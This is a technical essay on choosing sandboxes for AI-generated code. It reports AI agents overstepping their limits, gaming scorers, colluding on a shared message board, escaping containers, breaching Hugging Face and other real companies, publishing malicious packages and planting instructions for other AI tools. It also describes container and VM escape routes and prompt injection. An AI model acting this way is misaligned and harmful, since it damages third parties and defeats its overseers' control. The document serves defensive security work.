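In CaMeL, the attacker supplies only values, so this interpreter has an easier task than the one in smolagents, which failed to contain code that an attacker might have written. But a value can itself be an attack. For example, a deliberately malformed spreadsheet might exploit a flaw in the library that opens it, without misleading any model. The tool that reads the customer's file therefore needs a sandbox that can withstand hostile input, even when the operator has good reason to trust the program that calls the tool.

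## Models that overstep without an attacker

A model can write hostile code even when nobody has planted text in its context. In July 2026, agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into Hugging Face's servers because they were trying to pass a test. No outsider had prompted them, and nothing suggests they meant to harm either company.

A model with no harmful aim may still attack a sandbox deliberately if the sandbox prevents it from finishing its task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted. The controlled-source argument does not cover this behavior, because it is based on the assumption that a model with no harmful aim makes only mistakes.

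### Mistakes, overreach, cheating and independent aims

A mistake is a step that doesn't do what the model intended, as when Claude Code followed folder links into a live project and deleted the files there. Overreach means using access nobody granted in order to finish the task. Cursor's agent overreached when it hit a login problem at PocketOS and used a token meant for another purpose. A model exploits the scoring when it gets credit for a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. A model has an aim of its own if it pursues something that neither the operator nor the task calls for, such as copying itself to another machine.

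OpenAI's technical report on the July incident includes examples of overreach and reward hacking from training. One agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test copy of a social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and submitted an exact copy.

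Both agents received the reward, so training reinforced what they had done. OpenAI later found that both kinds of behaviour became more common during training that contributed to the model behind most of the July incident.

For choosing a sandbox, the main difference is what the model does when something blocks it.

| Kind of misbehaviour | What the model is trying to do | Likely response to a barrier |
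|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Finish the task | Stops, or repeats the error |
| Overreach | Finish the task | Looks for a way around the barrier |
| Exploiting the scoring | Get credit for the task | Looks for a way to the answer or the scorer |
| An aim of its own | Something nobody asked for | Depends on the aim, and could include hiding it |

A sandbox designed for mistakes assumes that the code won't look for a way out. Overreach and reward hacking both make that assumption unsafe.

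### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove it succeeded, the agent has to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and said that other methods would fail. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

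Each agent ran in a separate container with no direct internet access. It could install software through OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches packages from public registries and stores them. All the agents shared this Artifactory service, which could reach the internet.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI then found the intrusion, rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and resumed testing on 7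 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

About a day after the repairs, on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board inside Artifactory. The next day, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory, using a previously unreported flaw.

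On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used credentials like these together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets for users. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

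Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about activity on its internal systems. That day, agents had adapted a published attack on the Linux kernel to escape from a container and take over the host machine. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at the company on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate,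 and had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve with the permitted flaw, but within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

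OpenAI's scorer made no such check, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated. An operator looking only at the task could hardly have predicted that a nonexistent check would lead to an attack on another company.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Access to the scorer or information about it was a reason for 97 of them, but 89 also wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents overreached in trying to exploit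 the scoring.

Many of the agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and exceeded their instructions. One continued anyway, with the explanation "task impossible, peers doing it". A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would have been social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

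The agents' readiness to help each other was the closest thing to an independent aim. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this. But the help was aimed at passing the same test, and OpenAI thinks the agents learned to communicate this way by training with a collaboration tool. Their behaviour is better explained as a trained habit applied in the wrong place than as a separate goal, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose.

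The message board also weakens the third premise of the controlled-source argument, that the operator controls everything the model reads. A quarter of the 100 agents joined partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were dividing up the work. Being steered by another agent's messages is a form of prompt injection, even if that agent is a copy of the same model. An operator who wants a closed context therefore has to account for any shared service where other agents can leave text.

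OpenAI limited the investigation to dates that excluded the training runs in May and the later attack on its own systems. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They caught those agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had deceived them. The message counts are probably more reliable than the findings about motive, which depend on the agents' interpretations.

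### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. These six runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest in April.

Anthropic told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out of anything. Claude looked for hidden data, as instructed, and treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

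Three different models were involved, and they responded differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
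- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on Python's public registry. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude collected and used to get further into the company's systems.
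- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise, it stopped.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That description is fair for most of what happened, since a model told that everything is simulated has some reason to treat its targets as fictional. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which decided in two of its four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise, an assumption a cautious person would have checked.

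Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't show how often Claude would attack a real system it encountered, because in most runs it may not have encountered one. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agent has stayed within its limits.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a higher rate in a smaller test, in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' security classifiers. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

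Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

These percentages overstate how much independent evidence there is. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and reusable accounts it left behind.

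In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also planted instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them, so a model that oversteps can become the outside attacker in a prompt injection against someone else.

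No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, which protected the institute's other systems as its designers had intended. The agents targeted people outside, and a sandbox that protects only the host would not have helped those people.

AISI gives several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding its limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed models with safety training wouldn't need the instruction. It is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

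### The misconfiguration objection

All three disclosures come from tests of hacking ability, in which developers had removed safeguards and told models to break into computers. Anthropic's environment was connected to the internet by accident, and AISI's gave the agents more access than they needed. An operator could reasonably object that these cases are weak evidence of how a model would behave when charting a spreadsheet.

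OpenAI's evidence supports much of this objection. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It had let some agents work on a problem for far longer than its products permit, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its assigned ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, that rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standard instructions and software of OpenAI's products. An automatic reviewer available in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

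A hundredfold reduction is substantial, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If one run in ten attacked outside infrastructure before the reduction, one in a thousand still would, which is frequent for a company that runs thousands of agents on similar tasks. The reduction also comes from the product around the model, so an operator who connects the same model to their own software with a few lines of instructions may see a smaller reduction.

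The weakest part of the objection is its assumption that ordinary tasks don't lead to this behaviour. On 8 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet to complete. The spreadsheet referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to compromise Artifactory to reach the files, but failed.

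A few days later, another agent needed a missing file from a protein database. It found a Hugging Face user's access token exposed online and used it to look for the file. Neither this task nor the spreadsheet task was about hacking. Both incidents happened in training, however, and OpenAI does not say how often agents with ordinary tasks did such things.

Many of these tasks had something in common with the security tests. The agent could not finish with the tools it had. OpenAI found that models were especially likely to probe their environment when the internet or an expected tool was missing or broken. In ExploitGym, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

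*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

Ordinary work involves many similar obstacles, such as expired passwords, missing files and services that are down. The agent at PocketOS had no test to pass when it took the token, and neither did Claude when it tried to kill processes across Anthropic's cluster. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had collected dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies before the July disclosures.

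The evidence from ordinary use therefore shows agents using access that someone left available, but does not show them breaking through isolation boundaries. An agent has little reason to do either if the analyst's spreadsheet contains all the necessary figures and the charting package is already installed. If the spreadsheet refers to a file that the agent can't open, the analyst's position is closer to OpenAI's in May.

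Clear instructions may reduce the risk. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Operators can also check that a task is possible and tell the agent to report back if it gets stuck. But OpenAI's agents had an explicit rule about which method to use, discussed it at length, and looked for ways around it. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

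### How much skill to assume

A sandbox for injected code has to withstand whatever the attacker can supply. If the model oversteps by itself, the threat depends on the model's own hacking skill, which is now considerable in the leading models. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and adapted a published Linux attack to the machine they were on. The company now advises others to assume that models may be able to find and exploit new vulnerabilities. Soon after discovering the agents' attack, it required all code in its research environment to run in microVMs.

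A model needs less skill when the systems it can reach are poorly protected. Anthropic's models broke into real companies with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Many agents together can also do more than one agent alone. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents on the message board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. An operator who runs many agents that share a service should plan for their combined ability.

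The earlier spreadsheet example gave the model the "operator" integrity label. Lowering it to "public" would account for overreach, but all the model's code would then have the same label, whether or not outsiders had influenced it. Using the label only to record outside influence, and assessing the model's skill separately, would be more informative. Code labeled "operator" would then be unlikely to contain an outsider's attack, but could still contain an attempt to get around the sandbox.

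Models tend to become more skilled with each release, so an operator who updates the model may need a stronger sandbox even if the tasks stay the same. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. A provider may also replace the model without the operator's knowledge.

Newer models might also be less inclined to overstep. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. But Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, and overreach by OpenAI's research model increased during training. Testers can measure a model's ability to escape a given sandbox more directly than its inclination to try, so ability is a better basis for choosing a sandbox.

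## Which isolation boundaries hold against which code

Code can escape a sandbox by exploiting a flaw in the isolation boundary or by using access the operator left open. A boundary that contains an accidental deletion may not stop either, so each boundary's record against deliberate escape attempts by people and models matters.

An attacker who works through planted text will usually rely on published flaws and misconfigured sandboxes. A skilled adversary may know of an unpublished flaw, and can study the sandbox and keep trying. A capable model that oversteps is closer to the skilled adversary, since it can look for flaws itself.

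### How Monty grants access

Monty offers unusually good evidence about restricted interpreters, because Pydantic paid people to break it and published what happened.

Many sandboxes start with a complete computer, and the operator then removes the dangerous features. Pydantic calls this working backwards, because any feature the operator fails to restrict may let code escape. Monty starts with no access to the host except the clock and a source of random numbers.

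The operator then grants access by supplying named functions. In an example from Pydantic's *Security Model*, the function `get_price` takes a product code and returns a price. When the sandboxed code calls it, Monty pauses the code, the function runs outside the sandbox with all the permissions of the operator's program, and Monty resumes the code with the price. The code can get prices but can't reach whatever the function uses to look them up.

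Monty does not support outside packages, so the ten lines of Python for the analyst's chart could add up the monthly totals but could not load a charting library. The operator would have to write a `draw_chart` function that runs the library outside the sandbox. Hostile code would then choose the values that the library receives, and could use a flaw in the library to escape the sandbox.

Operators can also share a folder with the code. Monty opens the folder once and carries out every file operation relative to it, so the code cannot follow a link inside the folder to somewhere else on the disk. This should prevent accidents like Claude Code's deletion of a live project in September 2026.

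### The Monty bounty

Colvin (2026) announced *Hack Monty*, a competition that opened in April and offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of Monty and read a secret on Pydantic's server. A postmortem with the same title (Hewitt, 2026) reports that the server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs ran his own code on the server and read the secret in less than 48 hours. A second researcher, Stanislav Fort, earned $300 for finding a weakness in the competition's file system that did not expose the secret.

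Kwan's escape combined two flaws in how Monty manages memory. Monty is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler normally prevents a program from using memory it has already released. In a few marked sections, Monty's developers bypassed that protection for speed and simplicity and had to ensure safety themselves. Those sections were safe only if Monty's garbage collector, which reclaims memory the program no longer needs, never released an object still in use. The collector sometimes did, and an attacker could then replace the released object with one of their own.

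Pydantic corrected the collector in version 0.0.16 and rechecked the other marked sections. Hewitt concludes that the company has "more confidence than ever" in Monty and calls a single vulnerability after more than a million attacks a testament to its design. The number of requests is weak support for that, because they averaged about 2,300 per address and many were probably small variations on the same idea. The first escape came in under two days, which is more informative. Hewitt acknowledges that the collector's design still doesn't rule out the same kind of error in future.

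Colvin (2026) was more cautious in *Hack Monty 2*, writing that 1.5 million requests do not cover every possible attack. Pydantic, Hugging Face and the software company Prefect jointly funded the $10,000 prize for the second round, which opened on 30 May. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped or read either secret. Participants did find crashes and gaps in the resource limits.

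Two months without an escape is encouraging, though Pydantic's announcement does not include the number of people who tried. Someone with a working escape might also have kept it secret if they thought it was worth more than $10,000.

The third round ran in August, with a prize of up to $20,000. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, each connection got its own Monty process, with no second sandbox behind it. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, a page for its hosted version of Monty, mentions the round but doesn't give a result.

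In a small outside check in May, Willison (2026, *pydantic-monty investigation*) had Claude Code examine the latest release. Claude Code found that unsupported features and missing resources generally caused clean errors and did not give the code access to the host. This is useful evidence about mistakes, but much weaker evidence than the bounty about determined attackers.

### What Monty leaves to the operator

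Pydantic guarantees that code in Monty can reach only what the operator exposes to it, but not that what the operator exposes is safe. If the operator exposes a function that reads any file path it receives, the code can read the whole disk, however secure the interpreter is. Pydantic tells operators to check the values passed to their functions like any other untrusted input. For the analyst, `save_chart` should write to one fixed folder and not let the code choose the path.

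Monty now runs each session in a separate worker process, so a crash ends the worker but leaves the operator's program running. Pydantic made this change after the first bounty round because a Monty process "can never be made fully crash-proof" against hostile input, according to the description of version 1.7.0 (Pydantic, 2026).

A separate process does less to contain a takeover. Pydantic puts no container around the worker and does not filter its system calls, so code that takes over the interpreter can do whatever the operating system lets the worker do. Monty does not pass environment variables to workers, which keeps any passwords in them out of reach but does not protect files on the disk. Prefect similarly wrote that "a sandbox escape is a host compromise" about the earlier design, in which Monty ran inside the operator's own program.

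Several of Monty's defaults also suit a single user better than a public service. Monty may use the same worker for 1,000 sessions before replacing it, so an attacker who took over a worker could see other people's later sessions. Pydantic advises operators to replace the worker after every session if their users do not trust each other. Time limits restart with each new piece of code, so operators have to limit a session's total running time themselves. After code hits a memory or time limit, Monty can no longer guarantee the state of that session's memory, so the operator should discard the session.

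Monty can save a paused program and resume it later, for example after a person has approved its next step. It does not check whether someone has altered the saved copy. If an attacker can write to the place where these copies are stored, the operator has to verify each copy before loading it.

### Other restricted interpreters

Two flaws in other products support Pydantic's argument for starting with no access. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes a critical escape from mcp-run-python, an earlier Pydantic tool that ran Python inside a JavaScript program. The tool left open a bridge between the two languages, so any Python code, whether from a user or a model, could change the JavaScript environment around it. Similarly, code in the smolagents interpreter could use approved packages to reach functions that Hugging Face had meant to block.

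In April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported an escape from Terrarium, a sandbox from the AI company Cohere. Escaped code could run any command with full administrator rights inside Terrarium's container. It could also reach other services on the container's network and possibly escape the container. Cohere no longer actively maintains the project, so a fix is unlikely. The US vulnerability centre CERT/CC advised users to disable features that let people submit code.

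The container still helped Terrarium's users, because the attacker needed another flaw or a careless setting to reach the host. An operator who expects hostile code can likewise run Monty inside a container or virtual machine. A restricted interpreter by itself is a good choice for code that may contain mistakes, and a reasonable one for injected code if the operator installs updates and every function is harmless in an attacker's hands. Kwan's result is a good reason not to rely on a restricted interpreter alone against a skilled adversary.

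### SandboxEscapeBench

The best evidence on containers comes from SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can escape one. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) developed it at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and describe it in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They note that large cloud companies typically use microVMs or gVisor, while many open-source agents and local developer tools still rely on standard Docker containers.

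In each test, an agent can run commands inside a container and has to read a file on the host. The agent is told that it is in a container and has to escape, but not how. The host is a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers added on purpose:

| Layer | Scenarios | Where the weakness is |
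|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | Kubernetes: for example, exposed secrets or a way around its controls |
| Engine and runtime | 8 | The software that starts containers, or its settings: for example, a container with excessive privileges |
| Kernel | 6 | The host's kernel: for example, a published flaw that gives ordinary code administrator rights |

An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve it, and two others checked the ratings. Levels 1 and 2 should take a professional less than half an hour. Each model attempted every scenario five times, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

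The large models escaped reliably at levels 1 and 2, which included containers that had full privileges, could write to the host's folders, or could control Docker itself. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts (margin of error 26% to 56%). No model in the original tests escaped at level 4 or 5.

Across all the scenarios, Opus succeeded in 49% of attempts, Anthropic's smaller Haiku in 18%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The two smaller models often managed the simplest escapes but struggled when they had to adapt an exploit or carry out several steps in order.

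Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Many attempts cost around $1. At that price and a 40% success rate, an escape at level 3 would cost about $2.50 on average, which would hardly deter an attacker.

Newer models made the original results outdated within two months. Marchand and colleagues updated the paper to add GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found that Mythos Preview saturates the public benchmark. They gave the newer models 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens. The source of the improvement matters little to an operator, because an attacker can also buy more tokens.

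### What the benchmark says about ordinary containers

These results do not mean that Mythos Preview can escape from any container, because all 18 weaknesses in the benchmark were already public. An operator who installs updates and avoids the bad settings has closed every route that the benchmark measures. The benchmark leaves out unpublished flaws because a fixed set of known ones makes models easier to compare. It also has no monitoring, so an agent does not have to avoid detection.

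Bad settings are hard to avoid. Even specialists in container escapes left accidental openings in a test of container escapes, so a busy developer probably will too. While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered that models had found four unintended ways to reach the hidden file. Two used default login credentials in the virtual machine, and another used a kernel flaw that the researchers had not meant to include in that scenario.

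Models have also used such openings without being told to escape. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 found that the test machine exposed Docker's controls to the network. The model used them to start containers and read protected files.

A related flaw affected Claude Code's own sandbox, which uses a Linux tool called bubblewrap. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725 Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json*, versions before 2.1.2 failed to protect a settings file if it did not exist when the program started. Code inside the sandbox could create the file and supply settings to the program meant to restrict it. The error was in the choice of what to protect, and the Linux kernel worked as designed.

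Even a correctly configured container shares the host's kernel, and OpenAI's agents escaped one in July 2026 by attacking the kernel. Containers are therefore adequate against mistakes in the code and against injected code that exploits only flaws the operator has already fixed. They are a poor choice against a skilled adversary or a leading model with an incentive to escape.

### gVisor and microVMs

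gVisor and microVMs both place another kernel between the code and the host's, so an attacker normally needs a second flaw to take over the host.

Requiring an attacker to exploit two flaws helps most when the flaws are unrelated. If an attacker had an independent one-in-twenty chance of knowing each flaw, the chance of knowing both would be one in 400. In practice, a team that can find one such flaw is more likely to find the other, so the benefit against the best attackers is smaller than this suggests.

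SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test gVisor or microVMs. Its scenarios use Docker and Kubernetes, and Marchand and colleagues exclude escapes from virtual machines and attacks through shared processor hardware. The case for gVisor and microVMs therefore depends more on their design than on measured escape rates. That case is still strong because a class of attacks on the Linux kernel, including several that models can now carry out cheaply, no longer reaches the host directly.

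### The Claude Cowork escape

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic AI agent that works on files on the user's computer, had escaped from a virtual machine. The security company Accomplish AI ran the demonstration. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* quotes the company's researcher Oren Yomtov, who says the team connected a folder to a new session, sent one short message and watched the agent escape.

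Cowork ran its commands in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. The virtual machine could write to the Mac's file system through a shared connection that only the guest's administrator account was supposed to use. The agent became administrator by exploiting CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel. It could then reach any file that the Mac's user could, which Techzine says could include login keys and cloud credentials.

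There is no evidence in these accounts that the agent broke the virtual machine monitor. The kernel flaw gave it control of the guest, which microVM designers expect attackers to get sometimes. The agent escaped because Cowork's virtual machine had a writable connection to the host's files, which the agent could use once it controlled the guest. Firecracker with an equivalent connection would not have prevented the escape.

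SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that Linux's developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, more than a month before Accomplish AI disclosed the escape on 23 July. The article still calls the flaw a zero-day, which usually means that no fix exists. An updated guest kernel would have closed this escape route, but the next flaw of the same type would have reopened it.

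Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed. Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default, though SC Media UK reported that people who still ran it locally remained at risk. The researchers set out to show a weakness, so their demonstration is evidence about Cowork's sandbox and Claude's ability to use an exploit. It does not show that Claude would try to escape during an ordinary task such as organizing documents.

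### Flaws in virtual machine monitors

Attackers can also break the monitor itself. The security company Calif describes asking Claude to find an escape from UTM, a free program that runs virtual machines on Macs. UTM is built around QEMU, the large general-purpose monitor, and included an outdated version of it. The researchers asked Claude to look for new flaws as well as those already fixed in QEMU's current release. After a few more prompts, Claude found a flaw that let code in the guest run on the host.

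This is a more serious warning about virtual machines than the Cowork case, because the attack breaks through the boundary itself. It also suggests that models are making these escapes cheaper to develop, which weakens the common assumption that only very well-funded attackers can manage them. But UTM is a desktop program that includes an outdated copy of a very large virtual machine monitor. Firecracker is far smaller, so attackers have fewer places to look for a flaw.

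A microVM is the strongest of the four boundaries for general-purpose code, and gVisor is a good alternative for software that works with it. Both still need updates. An operator who holds many tenants' data should assume that an attacker may eventually have a working escape, and limit what the attacker could access on any one host.

### Testing a sandbox

Marchand and colleagues have published their scenarios, and an operator can test their own setup the same way. The operator puts a harmless secret outside the sandbox, gives a capable model access to the inside, tells it to retrieve the secret, and checks whether it succeeds. The whole test has to run inside a separate virtual machine with no real data or credentials, because a successful attempt is a real escape.

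The operator should also read the records of successful attempts. Marchand and colleagues found their accidental openings this way, and a count of successes would not have revealed them.

An escape proves that the sandbox has a weakness, but a failed attempt proves much less because a newer model or a larger budget might succeed. The change between March's results and Mythos Preview's is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the operator adopts a new model or attackers gain access to a much stronger one.

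This method tests for deliberate escapes. To test for mistakes, the operator can run a few scripts that try to delete a file outside the permitted folder, fill the disk or loop forever. These scripts take a few minutes to write and don't need a model.

### What each boundary costs

Vendors advertise start-up time more than any other overhead. Companies that built or sell one of the products measured the figures below, using different machines in different years.

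| Boundary or service | Time to start | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, inside the operator's program | 0.004 ms | Pydantic |
| Firecracker microVM | Under 125 ms | Amazon |
| Docker container | 195 ms | Pydantic |
| Hosted sandbox service | About 1,000 ms or more | Pydantic |

Pydantic's start-up figure of 0.004 milliseconds for Monty dates from before the company moved Monty into separate worker processes, and it excludes an optional check of the code that raises the total to 4.8 milliseconds. Pydantic now advertises a start in "milliseconds" for its hosted version. Monty is very probably still the fastest, but the gap between 0.004 and 195 milliseconds exaggerates the difference an operator would notice today.

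The difference in startup time is also usually small compared with the time the model takes. In Pydantic's example, an agent that compared the weather in two cities took 9.1 seconds using Monty. Starting a Docker container in 195 milliseconds would have added about 2%. By Amazon's figure, a microVM's startup time is in the same range as a container's, so an operator who already accepts a container's delay has little reason to reject a microVM on speed.

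Amazon's microVMs and Monty both have modest memory overhead. Pydantic says a Monty worker can need as little as 2 megabytes. The gap is larger for programs that pause for hours. According to Pydantic, a saved Monty session takes up a few kilobytes, while a saved microVM can take up gigabytes.

The more important drawback is that the code can do less. Pydantic recommends a container or virtual machine for coding agents that run build tools, install packages or work through a real file system. gVisor also can't run some software. A microVM runs almost anything, but the operator has to maintain a guest kernel and needs a host that can run virtual machines.

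For short scripts that call a few functions, it makes sense to run Monty inside a container, and the two together still start quickly. For general programming, the choice is between a container, gVisor and a microVM. The microVM gives more protection than the other two and is only slightly slower.

### Boundary against kind of code

The table applies only if the operator installs updates and leaves no open route around the boundary, such as Cowork's writable connection. Code from a leading model belongs in the last column if the model may have a reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, even if no outsider has influenced it.

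| Boundary | Code with mistakes | Injected code that uses published flaws | Code from a skilled adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter, such as Monty | Holds, if the granted functions limit what the code can change | Usually holds, if every granted function is safe to misuse | Not enough alone: a researcher broke Monty within 48 hours in April 2026 |
| Container | Holds, with limits on resources and write access | Holds if the settings are correct, which is easy to get wrong | Not enough: one unpublished kernel flaw may be sufficient |
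| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Holds, with the same limits | Should hold | Good protection: an attacker normally needs two flaws |
| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | Holds, with the same limits | Should hold | Best protection of the four, but escapes from virtual machines do exist |

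## Network access, credentials and files that leave the sandbox

Injected code can do serious harm even inside a perfectly isolated sandbox if it has a password, an internet connection or a folder of files that other programs will later open.

### A cloud password inside a microVM

Suppose the analyst's company keeps its customers' spreadsheets in a cloud storage account. The operator runs the agent in a fully updated microVM. The operator also puts the account's password in an environment variable and leaves the internet connection open, so that the code can fetch files and install packages. While working on the monthly chart, the agent reads a README that contains a planted instruction. The next program it writes downloads every customer's spreadsheets, sends them and the password to the attacker's server, and then draws the chart.

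The guest kernel, the virtual machine monitor and the host all worked as designed. The code never left the microVM, so an escape test like those in SandboxEscapeBench would not have detected a problem. The attacker can keep using the password from another machine after the operator shuts down the microVM.

The spreadsheets would also have been stolen if the code had run in a container. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a review of 14 sandboxes for Pillar Security, concludes that a microVM holding Amazon cloud credentials is not meaningfully more secure than a container holding the same ones. That is correct for this theft but too strong as a general rule, because the microVM still protects the host and other tenants better.

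Cohen and Fogel advise operators to ask what they are isolating the system from, and what they are putting inside the sandbox with the code. The answer to the first question depends on the threat. For code from untrusted users, they recommend a microVM and a way to detect attempts to cross the boundary. For prompt injection through outside content, they recommend network isolation and limits on what the code can read. The second question covers passwords in environment variables, readable credential files, and anything the code prints, because the output goes back to the model. An operator who asks only the first question could choose an excellent boundary and still expose the files inside it.

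### NVIDIA's order of controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, sets priorities for coding agents that may read hostile text. NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory:

- blocking network connections to arbitrary sites
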